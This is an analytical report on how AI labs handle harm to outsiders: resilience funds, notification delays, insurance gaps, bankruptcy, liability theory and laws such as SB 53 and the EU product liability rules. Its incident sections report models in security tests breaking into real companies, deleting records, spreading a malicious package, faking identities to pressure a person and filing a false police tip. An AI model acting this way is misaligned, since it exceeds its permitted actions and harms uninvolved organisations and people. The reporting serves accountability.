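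The OpenAI Foundation has far more money. Its $25 billion commitment covers health research and what it calls AI resilience, which OpenAI has compared to the cybersecurity industry that developed to protect power grids, hospitals and banks. In March 2026, the foundation said its resilience work would begin with biosecurity, the effects of AI on children and the safety of AI models. Better detection of epidemics would help public health services, and the foundation pays in cash, so recipients can hire people. But these priorities didn't include repairing the computers of small public bodies, and the foundation didn't say how much of the $25 billion would go to resilience.

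| | Cash | Credits for the lab's own models | Who can get help |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Project Glasswing | $4 million | Up to $100 million | About 150 organisations, and open-source groups |
| OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber | None announced with the programme | $10 million | Security workers who prove their identity |
| OpenAI Foundation's AI resilience work | Part of $25 billion, share not stated | None announced | Organisations the foundation chooses |
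| Google's university clinics | $20 million | None announced | Hospitals, schools, utilities and councils near a clinic |

These programmes all try to prevent attacks. If an attack succeeds, none of them promises the water utility money for the damage.

### When a model enters a stranger's systems

In the summer of 2026, labs had to tell other organisations that AI models had broken into their computers. The models were taking security tests, in which a tester gives a model an imaginary target to attack inside an environment that should be sealed off from the internet. OpenAI disclosed on 21 July that several of its models had escaped from such an environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

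Anthropic began checking its own records two days later, according to *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). It stopped all its security tests the same day, and by the next day it had found three incidents at three organisations. A mistake by Anthropic and Irregular, the company that built the tests, had left the models connected to the internet. Anthropic sent notices on Monday 27 July and published its account on 30 July. By then it had reached two of the three organisations.

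Three days is quick, given that European data protection law allows a company 72 hours after discovering a breach to tell the authorities. But the earliest incident happened in April, so Anthropic took about three months to find out what its model had done. The two organisations it reached hadn't noticed either.

A fourth, even earlier incident took place in January 2026, but Anthropic found it only in August because its July search had missed some records. In September Anthropic said it had notified all affected parties. By then it had searched roughly 481 million transcripts of its models' work, had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked relevant, and found nothing else as serious. The search was thorough, but Anthropic began it only after another lab's embarrassment. An organisation that a model has entered may learn of it only if the lab checks its own records, and some labs may not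 have done so.

Much less is public about Meta. In early August it confirmed that one of its models had used a security weakness to get into another company's service, and it attributed the incident to a misconfiguration by Irregular. Claims Journal repeated a report by The Information that the model had altered the company's internal systems. ABC News' *Meta says its AI model hacked another company* (2026) reported that Meta had promised to publish its findings, but Meta didn't say in its statement when it had told the company. Google has also confirmed that its models entered real companies' systems during tests.

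Government testers can make similar mistakes. The UK's AI Security Institute found that models from Anthropic and OpenAI had engaged in potentially harmful activity aimed at real people and organisations during its tests. In one case, a model created fake identities to press a person into approving malicious code. The institute contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it. It had deliberately given the models internet access, as Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) also notes.

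The labs and the institute had switched off protections that come with the public versions of the models, so these incidents aren't evidence of how often an ordinary customer's agent would do such things. They do show how labs treat outsiders when something goes wrong.

### The false murder tip

In the Philadelphia case, Anthropic had asked Claude Haiku 4.5 to invent tasks on randomly chosen web pages and carry them out. The instructions forbade logging in or buying anything but did not forbid submitting forms, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026). On 18 July the model submitted a form on the police's website for unsolved murders, claiming it might have seen someone near the scene.

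Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the website marked the tip as spam and never forwarded it to detectives, and that the police didn't know about it until Anthropic told them. CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026) reports that Anthropic told them on 7 October. That was 81 days after the tip, and the police called the delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable".

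They were right to complain even though the damage was small. If the spam filter had let the tip through, a detective might have spent days looking for a witness who didn't exist, and a family might have heard there was a new lead. A call from Anthropic in July would have prevented most of that, but waiting until October would have left very little to prevent.

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes other cases in which Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on outside servers. Claude also obtained data without the token or fee that the owner required. Some of the websites involved belonged to federal, state and local agencies. Anthropic judged the real-world impact minimal, notified each agency and briefed the White House.

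| | When it happened | When the lab told those affected | When the public heard |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Three organisations entered by Claude | From April 2026 | From 27 July | 30 July |
| Fourth Anthropic incident | January 2026 | By 9 September | 9 September |
| Company entered by Meta's model | Not given in Meta's statement | Not given in Meta's statement | Early August |
| False tip to Philadelphia police | 18 July 2026 | 7 October | 9 October |

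Anthropic has not named most of the companies that its models entered. A spokesperson declined to identify them, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported, and in October Anthropic said that it was withholding names partly at the organisations' request and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. Withholding names is sensible while the repairs are under way, but it becomes harder to defend later, because the people whose information was in those systems don't know which company to ask about it. They have to rely on the company to tell them, and it may be embarrassed about having had a weak password.

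### Repair and payment

On 30 July, Anthropic was working to repair the damage with the two organisations it had reached. This is part of the safety net, though it isn't clear how much work was involved. In the most serious case, Claude mistook a real company for the fictional one in the exercise because their names were similar, and got into a database with several hundred rows of real data. In September, Anthropic added that the model had also downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records, which the company hadn't mentioned in July. Recovering deleted records can take weeks if the company has no recent backup, far longer than the minutes needed to change a password.

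In another case, Claude uploaded a malicious package to a public software library, and 15 outside systems installed it within about an hour. The library's own security systems removed the package. One of the 15 systems belonged to a security company, and the model used stolen credentials to get further into that company's systems. For Meta's incident, the only public assurance about repairs came from Irregular, which told Reuters that there were "no current open issues". That assurance would be more convincing if it came from the company whose systems the model had entered.

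To protect others from a repeat, Anthropic now blocks dangerous actions as they happen and sets security requirements for outside testers. It has also cut live web access for its internal evaluations (Southern, 2026, *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*). The October disclosures also prompted a White House directive for AI companies to secure their systems (IANS, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites*).

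No lab has publicly reported paying an organisation that its model entered. Anthropic's July account describes repair work but no compensation, and the Reuters and Associated Press reports on Meta don't mention any. Labs may have settled privately, and some of the companies may not have wanted money. The victims' weak security also contributed, since Claude got in by basic means such as weak passwords. They now know about problems that a criminal might have found first, but they hadn't agreed to a test and had to investigate the intrusions.

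The average data breach now costs a record $5 million, according to a July headline in Claims Journal, but large companies push up the average. A small firm that paid investigators $300 an hour for 100 hours and a lawyer $20,000 to work out whom it had to notify would spend $50,000. Paying that much to 20 firms would cost a lab $1 million, which is trivial for a company with $131 billion on hand.

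Lawyers would probably advise a lab against making such a payment. A court might treat it as an admission of fault, later victims would expect the same, and the lab's insurer may refuse to cover a payment it hadn't approved. The lab can pay without accepting liability, as companies often do, and ask its insurer in advance. Later victims should expect the same, because the purpose of paying is to set a precedent. A lab could promise to pay the cost of investigation and repair, up to $100,000, within 30 days of confirming that its model entered someone's systems without permission. Anthropic could start by paying the fee where Claude took data that the owner charges for.

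Anyone who wants more than that will need evidence held by the lab. Anthropic's explanation also changed as it learned more. In July it called the incidents closer to operational failures than failures of the model, because Claude had seemed to believe that everything it saw was part of a simulation. By September it had concluded that Claude's reasoning was biased towards that belief despite considerable evidence against it, and that its models had been reckless. Anthropic deserves credit for publishing a correction that makes it look worse. It also agreed to give METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, wide access to its transcripts and staff. In OpenAI's case, a group of Republican state attorneys general asked the company to preserve its documents about Hugging Face. The water utility could not arrange that kind of access or document preservation by itself.

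### Losing access to a model

A public service can also lose access to a model that still works. In February 2026, President Trump ordered the US defence department to stop using Claude, the first frontier model on its classified networks, within six months. That same evening, OpenAI announced an agreement to supply the department. If a state government gave the county hospital the same order, the hospital would have less money than the department to manage the change, and no rival lab would offer a replacement within hours.

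In June 2026 the US government imposed an export control on Anthropic's models. Export controls limit what a company may supply abroad, so they are a particular worry for public services outside the United States. A hospital in Spain could pay its bills, follow every rule and still lose access to a model because of a US government decision. The lab couldn't make an exception without the government's permission.

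Outages are shorter but much more common. On 10 June 2025, ChatGPT and other OpenAI services failed or worked unreliably for more than ten hours after a routine update cut many of the company's servers off from its network. Business contracts for online services often promise 99.9% availability, which allows almost nine hours of failure a year. If the supplier misses the target, the customer usually gets a credit against its next bill, which doesn't cover costs such as overtime for nurses who stayed late to sort referrals by hand.

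A better precedent comes from outside AI. In February 2024, criminals forced Change Healthcare, which processes payments for much of American medicine, to take its systems offline. Many hospitals and doctors couldn't bill insurers for weeks. UnitedHealth, which owns the company, lent them about $9 billion without interest, and the loans let them pay their staff. UnitedHealth could afford this because the rest of its business was still running, but a lab that had just lost its main product might be short of cash itself.

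### What a public body can do for itself

A public body can prepare for most of these problems without a lab's help. It can begin by listing every task that depends on a model, including tasks inside software it buys. For example, a council with no Anthropic contract may use planning software that stops working when Claude is unavailable.

For each task, staff can then work out how long they could manage without the model. A council that uses a chatbot to draft letters can wait until it comes back, but a hospital that uses one to pick out urgent referrals may have only a few hours before a delay becomes dangerous.

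People are usually the cheapest fallback for urgent work, provided they remember how to do it. The hospital could sort referrals by hand for one day every few months, which would also show whether its doctors were losing skills. This takes staff time, and managers will be tempted to skip it once the model has worked well for a year.

A second supplier helps if the hospital has already tested that supplier's model on the same work. It helps less if both suppliers rent computers from the same cloud company, because one outage could stop both. An open-weight model on the hospital's own machines avoids that problem, and no lab can withdraw it, but it is usually less capable and somebody has to maintain it. Suppose a second supplier costs $20,000 a year and a day without a model costs the hospital $15,000 in cancelled appointments. The second supplier is worth paying for if it prevents two such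 days a year, but not if it prevents only one.

Contracts can also provide some protection. The hospital could ask for six months' notice before a lab withdraws a model, help moving to another one, and a promise to report any incident within three days. A lab would probably refuse a single small hospital, but it might agree if a state were buying for 200 of them.

The water utility has no contract to negotiate, so it needs to make its systems harder to break into. Its technician can replace default passwords, turn on automatic updates where they won't interrupt the pumps, and keep an offline copy of the billing records. If a model deleted the originals, the utility could restore them without waiting for a lab to discover what had happened. It should also write down how to run the pumps by hand.

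### The six questions for an organisation

Neither the water utility nor the hospital can insist on any of the help that labs now offer.

| | Project Glasswing | OpenAI Foundation's AI resilience work | A lab's help after an incident |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Whom it covers, and for what loss | About 150 organisations, for finding and repairing weaknesses; no losses | Organisations with suitable projects; no losses | Organisations that the lab knows its model has entered, for some repair work |
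| Set aside or promised | Promised, mostly as credits | Set aside in a charity, but not for any particular victim | Neither |
| Trigger | Admission to the programme | A grant | The lab finds the incident and chooses to help |
| Who decides | Anthropic | The foundation | The lab |
| Withdrawal | Anthropic can change or end the programme | The foundation can change its priorities | At any time |
| Size beside the loss | $4 million in cash, or $80 for each US water system | No separate figure in the March 2026 plans | No reported payments, against perhaps $50,000 for a small firm's clean-up |

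## Whether a lab could pay for a large loss

At its third-quarter pace, Anthropic takes in more than $50,000, the cost of a small firm's clean-up, every half minute. It could pay thousands of such claims without difficulty. But victims of a catastrophe that cost hundreds of billions of dollars might not be paid in full, because they can't collect more than the lab and its insurers have.

### Anthropic's warning about insurance

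Zeballos-Roig reports that Anthropic tells investors its insurance policies may not match the "scale of harm" an AI incident could cause. According to EconoTimes, Anthropic also says that a single insurer, or even the whole industry, may lack the capacity or expertise to cover a catastrophe.

Capacity is the amount insurers can promise to pay without risking their own collapse. Munich Re, which insures other insurers, estimated that businesses worldwide spent about $15 billion on cyber insurance in 2024. At that rate, a single $1 trillion claim would use up about 65 years of premiums. Insurers hold much more capital than that, but they need it to cover other risks, such as hurricanes and car crashes.

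Insurers set their prices from past losses. They have records of millions of house fires but none of an AI catastrophe, and a new model may fail in ways its predecessor didn't. A flaw in a popular model could also hurt thousands of businesses at once, whereas a warehouse fire doesn't damage warehouses in other cities. An executive at the insurance broker Aon told the Financial Times in November 2025 that insurers could handle a $400 million loss at one company, but not an AI agent's mistake that caused 10,000 losses at once.

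Anthropic's warning therefore seems to be more than legal caution. The cyber chief of the insurer Liberty called it "a signal", according to *Anthropic’s IPO warning on AI catastrophe risk is “a signal”* (Sellers, 2026).

### The copyright settlement

The best example so far of a lab compensating a large group of people is Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement with authors and publishers. Three authors sued the company in 2024 for downloading their books from pirate websites. In June 2025 a judge ruled that training Claude on books was fair use, but that keeping more than 7 million pirated copies in a library was not. Anthropic settled before a trial over damages that could have reached hundreds of billions of dollars, according to Claims Journal's *Judge Approves Anthropic's $1.5B Settlement of Copyright Lawsuit* (2026).

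That estimate probably counts far more books than the settlement does. The settlement covers 482,460 works, which would have cost Anthropic about $72 billion at the legal maximum of $150,000 each. The authors accepted about 2% of that. Authors Guild's *Court Grants Final Approval of $1.5 Billion Anthropic Copyright Settlement* (2026) reports that the court approved the deal because the authors might have won nothing at trial, a higher court might have cut a huge award, and $3,000 a work was already four times the legal minimum.

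The administrator reached copyright owners for 99.5% of the works, and owners claimed 91.3% of them, compared with about 10% in a typical class action, according to the Authors Guild's *Bartz v. Anthropic Settlement*. Each work earns the same amount. For most books, the author and publisher split it equally unless their contract sets a different split, while self-published authors keep all of it. If a book's owners disagree, the administrator holds the money in escrow and a court-appointed official can resolve the dispute, according to the Anthropic Copyright Settlement website. The judge awarded the lawyers about $101.6 million of the $187.5 million they had requested, which left more for the owners.

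*Anthropic's $1.5 Billion Copyright Payout Begins* (Faisal, 2026) reports that authors began receiving money in the week of 23 November 2026. The first payment was $2,203.56 per work, about 70% of the total. The rest depends on Anthropic's final deposit, due within 30 days of its share sale. Anthropic had agreed to pay in four instalments. This was sensible for the company, which had just raised $13 billion and would otherwise have had to hand over more than a tenth of it at once, but the authors waited nearly 15 months for their first payment.

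These victims had advantages that most people harmed by AI wouldn't have. The pirated files showed which books Anthropic had taken, the copyright register helped identify the owners, and the law set a minimum award for each work. Even so, authors whose publishers hadn't registered their books on time got nothing from the settlement, though Macmillan offered to compensate its own authors. Patients harmed by a hospital's AI model would have to prove what caused their injuries and how much they had lost as a result.

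Sellers reports that insurance didn't fully pay for the settlement. The Financial Times had reported in October 2025 that Anthropic was using some of its own money. One possible reason is that California law doesn't let insurers pay for harm that a policyholder causes wilfully, and Anthropic downloaded the 7 million books deliberately. A lab that released a model it knew to be dangerous could face the same problem.

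### Which policies might pay

A company usually buys several kinds of liability insurance, most of which insurers designed before AI models could act on their own.

| Policy | What it usually covers | Where an AI claim may fall outside it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| General liability | Injuries, damage to physical property, and some claims such as libel | Lost data usually isn't physical property |
| Cyber | The cost of a breach in the policyholder's own systems, and claims that follow from it | The lab's model may have broken into someone else's systems |
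| Professional liability | Clients' financial losses from the policyholder's mistakes | The victim may not be a client, and many policies exclude injuries |

Suppose a lab's model gets into a water utility's systems, bursts a main by raising the pressure and deletes the billing records. The lab's general liability policy might pay for the main but probably not for the records. The lab's cyber insurer could argue that it owed nothing because nobody had breached the lab. The utility would probably get money fastest from its own cyber insurer, if it had one, because it wouldn't have to prove that the lab was at fault. That insurer could then sue the lab to recover what it had paid.

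Lawyers sometimes call this kind of uncertain protection "silent AI" cover, because the policy neither includes nor excludes AI. Insurers have started to end the uncertainty by excluding AI. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for US insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies in January 2026. W. R. Berkley drafted a broader exclusion for professional liability and some other policies that would bar claims connected with almost any use of AI. The Financial Times reported in November 2025 that AIG, Great American and W. R. Berkley had asked regulators for permission to use AI exclusions, although AIG said it had no plans to use them at that time. Claims Journal reported growing interest in such exclusions in a July 2026 headline.

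These exclusions also affect the labs' customers. If the county hospital's insurer excludes AI, and the hospital's contract limits the lab's liability to a year's fees, the hospital may have to compensate an injured patient out of its own budget.

*The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (Allen, 2026), a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, proposes four policy measures to strengthen the market for AI insurance. Allen sees insurance as a way to speed up adoption, since a hospital is more likely to try a new tool if someone will cover losses from the tool's mistakes.

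The exclusions could eventually lead to better cover. When insurers gradually removed cyber risks from general policies, businesses bought separate cyber insurance. Munich Re has insured the performance of AI systems since 2018, and the specialist Armilla began offering AI liability cover through Lloyd's of London in 2025. But these products mainly suit businesses that want protection from ordinary AI failures. Cover worth tens of millions of dollars would be useful to a hospital, but it would pay almost none of a claim against a lab for hundreds of billions.

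### Labs as their own insurers

The Financial Times reported in October 2025 that OpenAI and Anthropic had considered using their investors' money to settle claims. Some of its sources said OpenAI had bought up to $300 million of cover for new AI risks, while another said the amount was much lower. Even $300 million would have paid only a fifth of Anthropic's copyright settlement.

OpenAI had also discussed creating a captive, an insurance company owned by the business it insures. OpenAI said that it had insurance and was evaluating other arrangements, but had no captive at the time. It declined to discuss its future plans.

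A captive insurer would be better than a vague promise to use the company's cash. It is a separate legal entity, its regulator requires it to keep reserves, and it can buy extra cover from larger insurers. But the parent has to put in the money, and a captive with $1 billion can't pay a $100 billion claim. The Deepwater Horizon disaster cost BP more than $65 billion, and BP's captive had a limit of $700 million per event, about 1% of that total. BP paid nearly all of the rest by selling assets and using profits from its other oil fields.

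### Anthropic's cash and its bills

Anthropic now has more money than the $131 billion that Mowshowitz found in its October filing. Zinner reports that it expects to keep about $117 billion from its public offering and a private sale to seven companies in November. That brings the total to about $248 billion, not counting what it has earned and spent since. However, $12.5 billion of the new money replaces funding that Google and the chipmaker AMD had already agreed to provide later, so the sale strengthened Anthropic's finances by somewhat less than the amount raised.

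According to Rijo, Anthropic has committed to spending about $900 billion on computing over two decades. These commitments differ from a bank loan because Anthropic will get computing power in return, and its customers currently pay for much of it. Third-quarter revenue was equivalent to $68 billion a year, close to the $70.7 billion that falls due in the twelve months after September. The operating loss was small, at $567 million, and included a $2 billion noncash charge for matching employees' donations.

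If a disaster cut Anthropic's revenue in half and its bills stayed at their current level, the company would be short by nearly $37 billion a year before paying its staff or lawyers. After three years, the $248 billion would have shrunk to about $138 billion. Serious lawsuits take years, so the victims might still be waiting for a judgment.

Anthropic could try to sell some of its computing capacity to other companies. It spent $5 billion on short-term computing in the third quarter, at prices well above those in its long-term contracts, which suggests that spare capacity is valuable. But if governments restricted all advanced models after the disaster, other labs would need less computing too.

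Outside funding might also disappear when Anthropic needed it most. Zinner reports that Google could provide another $10 billion, but Rijo found that Google can tie its funding to revenue targets, which a lab would probably miss after a catastrophe. Anthropic could also borrow through Broadcom's notes, but the 9% interest is added to the debt rather than paid in cash. If Anthropic borrowed the full $42 billion at once, it would owe about $65 billion after five years.

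### OpenAI, Google and Meta

Google and Meta could pay for a larger loss than Anthropic because each has a business that would survive the withdrawal of its AI models, not because they have more cash. Alphabet, Google's parent company, ended 2025 with about $127 billion in cash and short-term investments, and Meta with about $82 billion. Alphabet made a profit of about $132 billion that year, mostly from advertising, and Meta made about $60 billion. At those rates, Alphabet could pay for a $500 billion loss with less than four years of profits, while Meta would need more than eight. Both would have to cut their spending on data centres.

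A parent company doesn't normally have to pay its subsidiary's debts, so it matters which company the victims can sue. This may not be a serious obstacle for people harmed by Gemini, since Google LLC provides the chatbot and also runs the search business.

OpenAI is more like Anthropic, because it has no older business to fall back on. In March 2026 it announced $122 billion of new funding, some of it conditional. In November 2025, Sam Altman had put its computing commitments at about $1.4 trillion over eight years. Its revenue was then running at roughly $20 billion a year. OpenAI has grown since and may have renegotiated some of those commitments, but if its customers left, it would still face a large gap between its revenue and what it had committed to spend.

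Altman also wrote in November 2025 that taxpayers shouldn't bail out companies that make bad business decisions. This is a fair rule for investors, but people harmed by a model didn't make those decisions. If the lab couldn't pay and the government refused to help, the people harmed would bear the loss.

### The order of payment in bankruptcy

If a US company goes bankrupt, lenders with collateral are paid first, from the assets that secure their loans. The costs of the bankruptcy come next, followed by some wages and taxes. Victims with court awards usually share what remains with suppliers and lenders that have no collateral, before shareholders get anything.

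Suppose a lab has $140 billion left after paying the creditors who rank ahead of the victims. Courts have awarded the victims $300 billion, while suppliers and other creditors claim $400 billion for unpaid bills and broken contracts. The claims total $700 billion, so everyone gets 20 cents on the dollar. The victims receive $60 billion and the other creditors $80 billion. In practice, suppliers might claim less because they could rent their computers to someone else, and the victims would then get a larger share.

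Liability insurance helps here because the money generally goes to the people harmed, and chip suppliers can't share in it. In this example, the victims would get only about $430 million of an extra $1 billion in the lab's own cash, but they could get all of a $1 billion insurance payout.

A lab could keep operating through bankruptcy. The Californian power company PG&E filed for bankruptcy in 2019 because its equipment had started deadly wildfires. It kept supplying power and set up a $13.5 billion trust for the victims, half of it in PG&E shares. The trust eventually paid about 70% of what it judged their claims to be worth. A lab might manage something similar, but most of PG&E's customers had no other power company to switch to, whereas a business that has lost confidence in Claude can switch to Gemini in a week.

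### The judgment-proof problem

A company is judgment-proof if it can't pay a court award because the loss exceeds its assets and insurance. The economist Steven Shavell showed in 1986 that such a company has less reason to be careful, because it ignores the part of the loss that it couldn't pay.

Suppose a lab with assets *A* faces a loss *L* with probability *p* each year. Society's expected yearly loss is *p* × *L*, but the lab can't lose more than it owns, so its own expected loss is *p* times the smaller of *A* and *L*. If the lab has $130 billion, close to what Anthropic held before the share sale, and faces a 0.1% yearly chance of a $1 trillion loss, society's expected loss is $1 billion a year and the lab's is $0.13 billion. The lab therefore has 13% of the full incentive to prevent the loss.

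| Size of the loss | Incentive with $130 billion | Incentive with $248 billion |
| --- | --- | --- |
| $100 billion | 100% | 100% |
| $500 billion | 26% | 50% |
| $1 trillion | 13% | 25% |
| $5 trillion | 3% | 5% |

A safety test that cost $300 million a year and halved the chance of the $1 trillion loss would save society an average of $500 million a year, so someone should pay for it. But it would save a lab with $130 billion only $65 million a year, and a lab with $248 billion only $124 million. A lab that considered only its own expected costs would skip the test unless it had at least $600 billion to lose.

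Insurance can restore some of the incentive if the insurer inspects the lab and charges less for safer practices. But Shavell also found that a company with few assets has less reason to buy full insurance voluntarily, because part of the premium would cover losses it could escape through bankruptcy.

The formula also assumes that a court would always hold the lab liable. If victims won only half the time, the 13% would fall to 6.5%.

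### Reputation, personal wealth and irreparable harm

The formula leaves out the value of a lab's future business. If a catastrophe cut Anthropic's $1.5 trillion valuation by 70%, shareholders would lose $1.05 trillion, slightly more than the $1 trillion of harm in the example, even if no court ordered the company to pay. By this estimate, a successful lab has roughly as much incentive to be careful as it would if it had to pay for all the harm.

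This is the best reason to doubt that being judgment-proof will make labs reckless. But reputation protects victims only if people learn which lab was responsible. If a criminal used a model to attack hospitals and nobody traced the attack to the model, the lab's reputation would not suffer. Customers may also care less about harm to strangers than about a reliable service. A lab running out of money has little value left to lose, so it may take a risk that a healthy lab would avoid.

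Managers have their own money at stake too. Anthropic's seven founders held stock worth about $140 billion at $83 a share, so a 70% fall in the price would cost them about $98 billion. They have pledged most of this wealth to good causes, but presumably they don't want to lose it either. Ordinary employees with stock options have a weaker incentive to avoid a large loss, because an option's value can rise a lot but can't fall below zero.

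Many people at these companies would want to prevent mass deaths even if they owned no shares. But managers with good intentions and a large fortune at stake can still misjudge the risk. If they put the chance of disaster at 0.001% a year when it is really 0.1%, they will think the $300 million test saves only $5 million on average, even if they count every dollar of harm to the public.

No realistic amount of money would cover the worst losses. The US Department of Transportation valued preventing one death at $13.7 million in 2024. At that value, $1 trillion corresponds to about 73,000 deaths, and an engineered epidemic that killed a million people would be a $13.7 trillion loss. Anthropic's $248 billion would cover less than 2% of that.

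## What the law already requires of the labs

Victims get money from a lab only if the lab chooses to pay or a court orders it to. The laws that governments have written for frontier labs mostly require them to assess their models and report serious accidents. Compensation depends instead on much older law about careless conduct and defective products, which judges have only begun to apply to AI.

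Of the four recent laws that matter most, only one pays victims.

| | Start date | Main effect | Deadline for reporting an incident | Most a lab can owe |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| California's SB 53 | 1 January 2026 | Reveals harm | 15 days, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger | $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act | 1 January 2027 | Reveals harm | 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
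| EU AI Act, for the most capable models | August 2025, with fines from August 2026 | Prevents and reveals harm | 2 to 15 days under a voluntary code | 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is greater |
| EU Product Liability Directive | Products placed on the market from 9 December 2026 | Pays for harm | None | No limit |

None of the four laws requires a lab to hold insurance or keep money in reserve. California does require employers to insure their staff against injuries at work, but while that insurance covers an Anthropic engineer who hurts her back moving a server, it doesn't cover a patient harmed by Claude.

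### California and New York

California's SB 53 was the first law of its kind in the United States. *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025), by the law firm Goodwin, describes it as a milder successor to SB 1047, which the state's governor vetoed in 2024. The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace (2025) found that several states shifted their focus from liability to transparency after that veto.

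California's SB 53 applies to developers that train a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. Its main duties fall on those with over $500 million in annual revenue, which OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta easily exceed. These companies must publish a safety framework, follow it, and summarise their risk assessments whenever they release a new model. According to the unofficial copy of the law in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the state can fine a large developer that breaks its own framework. A lab can still weaken its framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

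California requires labs to report only a narrow set of incidents to its Office of Emergency Services. A lab must report if it loses control of a model and someone is hurt, if someone steals a model and a person is hurt as a result, or if a model deceives the lab in a way that makes a catastrophe materially more likely. It must report other harm only if the harm is catastrophic, meaning that a single incident kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage.

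By that standard, Anthropic probably had no duty to tell the state about its models' break-ins or the false murder tip. Nobody was hurt, the damage was far below $1 billion, and the problem wasn't a model deceiving Anthropic. Most of what could happen to the water utility probably wouldn't have to be reported either.

Even when SB 53 requires a lab to report an incident, it doesn't require the lab to tell the victims. The reports are exempt from California's public records law, and the Office of Emergency Services will publish only anonymised summaries, starting in 2027. The law does require a developer to publish a way to contact it with each new model, which could at least give the utility's technician somewhere to write.

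The fines are small for companies of this size. Legislators cut the maximum from $10 million to $1 million before passing the bill, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. Only the attorney general can sue for these penalties, and victims have no claim to the money.

New York's RAISE Act will work much like California's law. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* explains that the two laws share a definition of catastrophic risk and require identical safety frameworks. New York's definition of a reportable incident, as quoted in IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)*, is also very close to California's. The main difference is the reporting deadline, which *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) gives as 72 hours in New York and 15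 days in California.

The original New York bill was tougher. It allowed fines of $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, but gave victims no right to sue under it, according to IAPP's *NY sends AI frontier model bill to the governor's desk*. The law firm Davis Polk notes that a new office in the state's financial services department will share enforcement with the attorney general. Large developers must contribute to the office's running costs, according to the legislative tracker BillTrack50.

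The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) reports that Illinois has since become the third state with such a law. Illinois's SB 315 goes further on prevention by requiring outside evaluation of models.

Disclosure can still help someone who sues. If a lab promised in its framework to test agents for break-ins and then skipped the test, a victim's lawyer could use that to show carelessness. When a lab blacks out passages in a published document, SB 53 also requires it to keep those passages for five years, and a court might order the lab to hand them over. The law doesn't change existing rights to compensation.

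Another California law, SB 243, does let some users sue directly. Since January 2026, it has required companies that run "companion chatbots" to have a procedure for responding to users who talk about suicide. Anyone injured by a violation can seek their actual loss or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater. OpenAI could argue that ChatGPT is a general assistant and not a companion, but that would be harder to argue in the case of someone who talked to it every night.

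### Europe's two laws

The EU AI Act has stricter rules for models that pose what it calls systemic risk. It presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold, poses such a risk. Developers must test these models, reduce the risks, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* found that the Act covers more models than any American state law and a wider set of harms, including disrupted infrastructure and violations of people's rights.

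Under the EU's AI Act, a single death can count as a serious incident. A code of practice sets the reporting deadlines, giving developers two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure and ten to report a death. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the whole code, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused to sign but still has to obey the act.

A fine of 3% of annual revenue would cost Anthropic about $2 billion at its third-quarter pace, far more than it could owe for a few violations in California. The money would go to the public budget, so an injured person would have to seek compensation under another law.

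The EU's revised Product Liability Directive treats software, including AI, as a product. It imposes strict liability, which means a defendant must pay for the harm its defective product causes even if it wasn't careless. The victim still has to prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the damage. This is hard when only the lab can see how the model works, so the directive lets a court order the lab to disclose evidence. If the lab refuses, the court must presume that the product was defective. The court can also presume a defect or a causal link if the technology makes proof excessively difficult and the victim's account is likely.

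The directive covers death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to private property and the loss of personal data. A lab can't exclude or limit this liability in its terms, so a $100 cap wouldn't apply to a European user's injury claim. Only individuals can claim, so a European water utility would get nothing under the directive for a burst main. A bookkeeper who lost only wages would also get nothing, because the directive doesn't cover that kind of loss.

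Chatbot advice may be the hardest case. In 2021 the EU's top court considered an Austrian newspaper column that told readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for two to five hours, when the author had meant minutes. A reader followed the advice and injured her foot. The court ruled that the newspaper wasn't a defective product, because the fault lay in the information and not in the physical paper. A lab would probably cite this case if its chatbot gave dangerous medical advice. The victim could reply that the product is the software that produced the advice. This seems the better argument, since otherwise the directive would cover little of what chatbots do, but courts aren't bound to accept it.

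In 2022, the European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive to help with negligence claims. It would have made companies disclose evidence about high-risk systems and let courts presume a causal link in some cases. In February 2025, the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. This hurt companies and public bodies more than individuals. Without the directive, the European water utility has to rely on its own country's negligence law.

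Claims that cross borders are harder still. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (Tran, 2026) gives the example of a firm in Southeast Asia that builds a medical chatbot on an American company's open model. Patients may have a fairly clear claim against the local firm, but it is unsettled whether the American developer owes them anything.

### What an American victim must prove

The US has no equivalent of the European directive for AI. A victim usually sues under state law for negligence or a defective product.

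To win a negligence claim, a victim must prove that the lab owed them a duty of care, that it breached that duty, that the breach caused the harm, and that the law compensates the kind of loss they suffered. AI Frontiers' *We're Not Ready for AI Liability* explains that courts decide whether a defendant was careless by considering the foreseeable risks, the severity of the possible harm and the burden of the precautions. The Institute for Law & AI supports liability because it draws on the private sector's expertise, but doubts that the ordinary standard of reasonable care can manage the worst AI risks. A lab can be as careful as its rivals and still cause terrible harm if nobody in the industry knows how to make a model safe.

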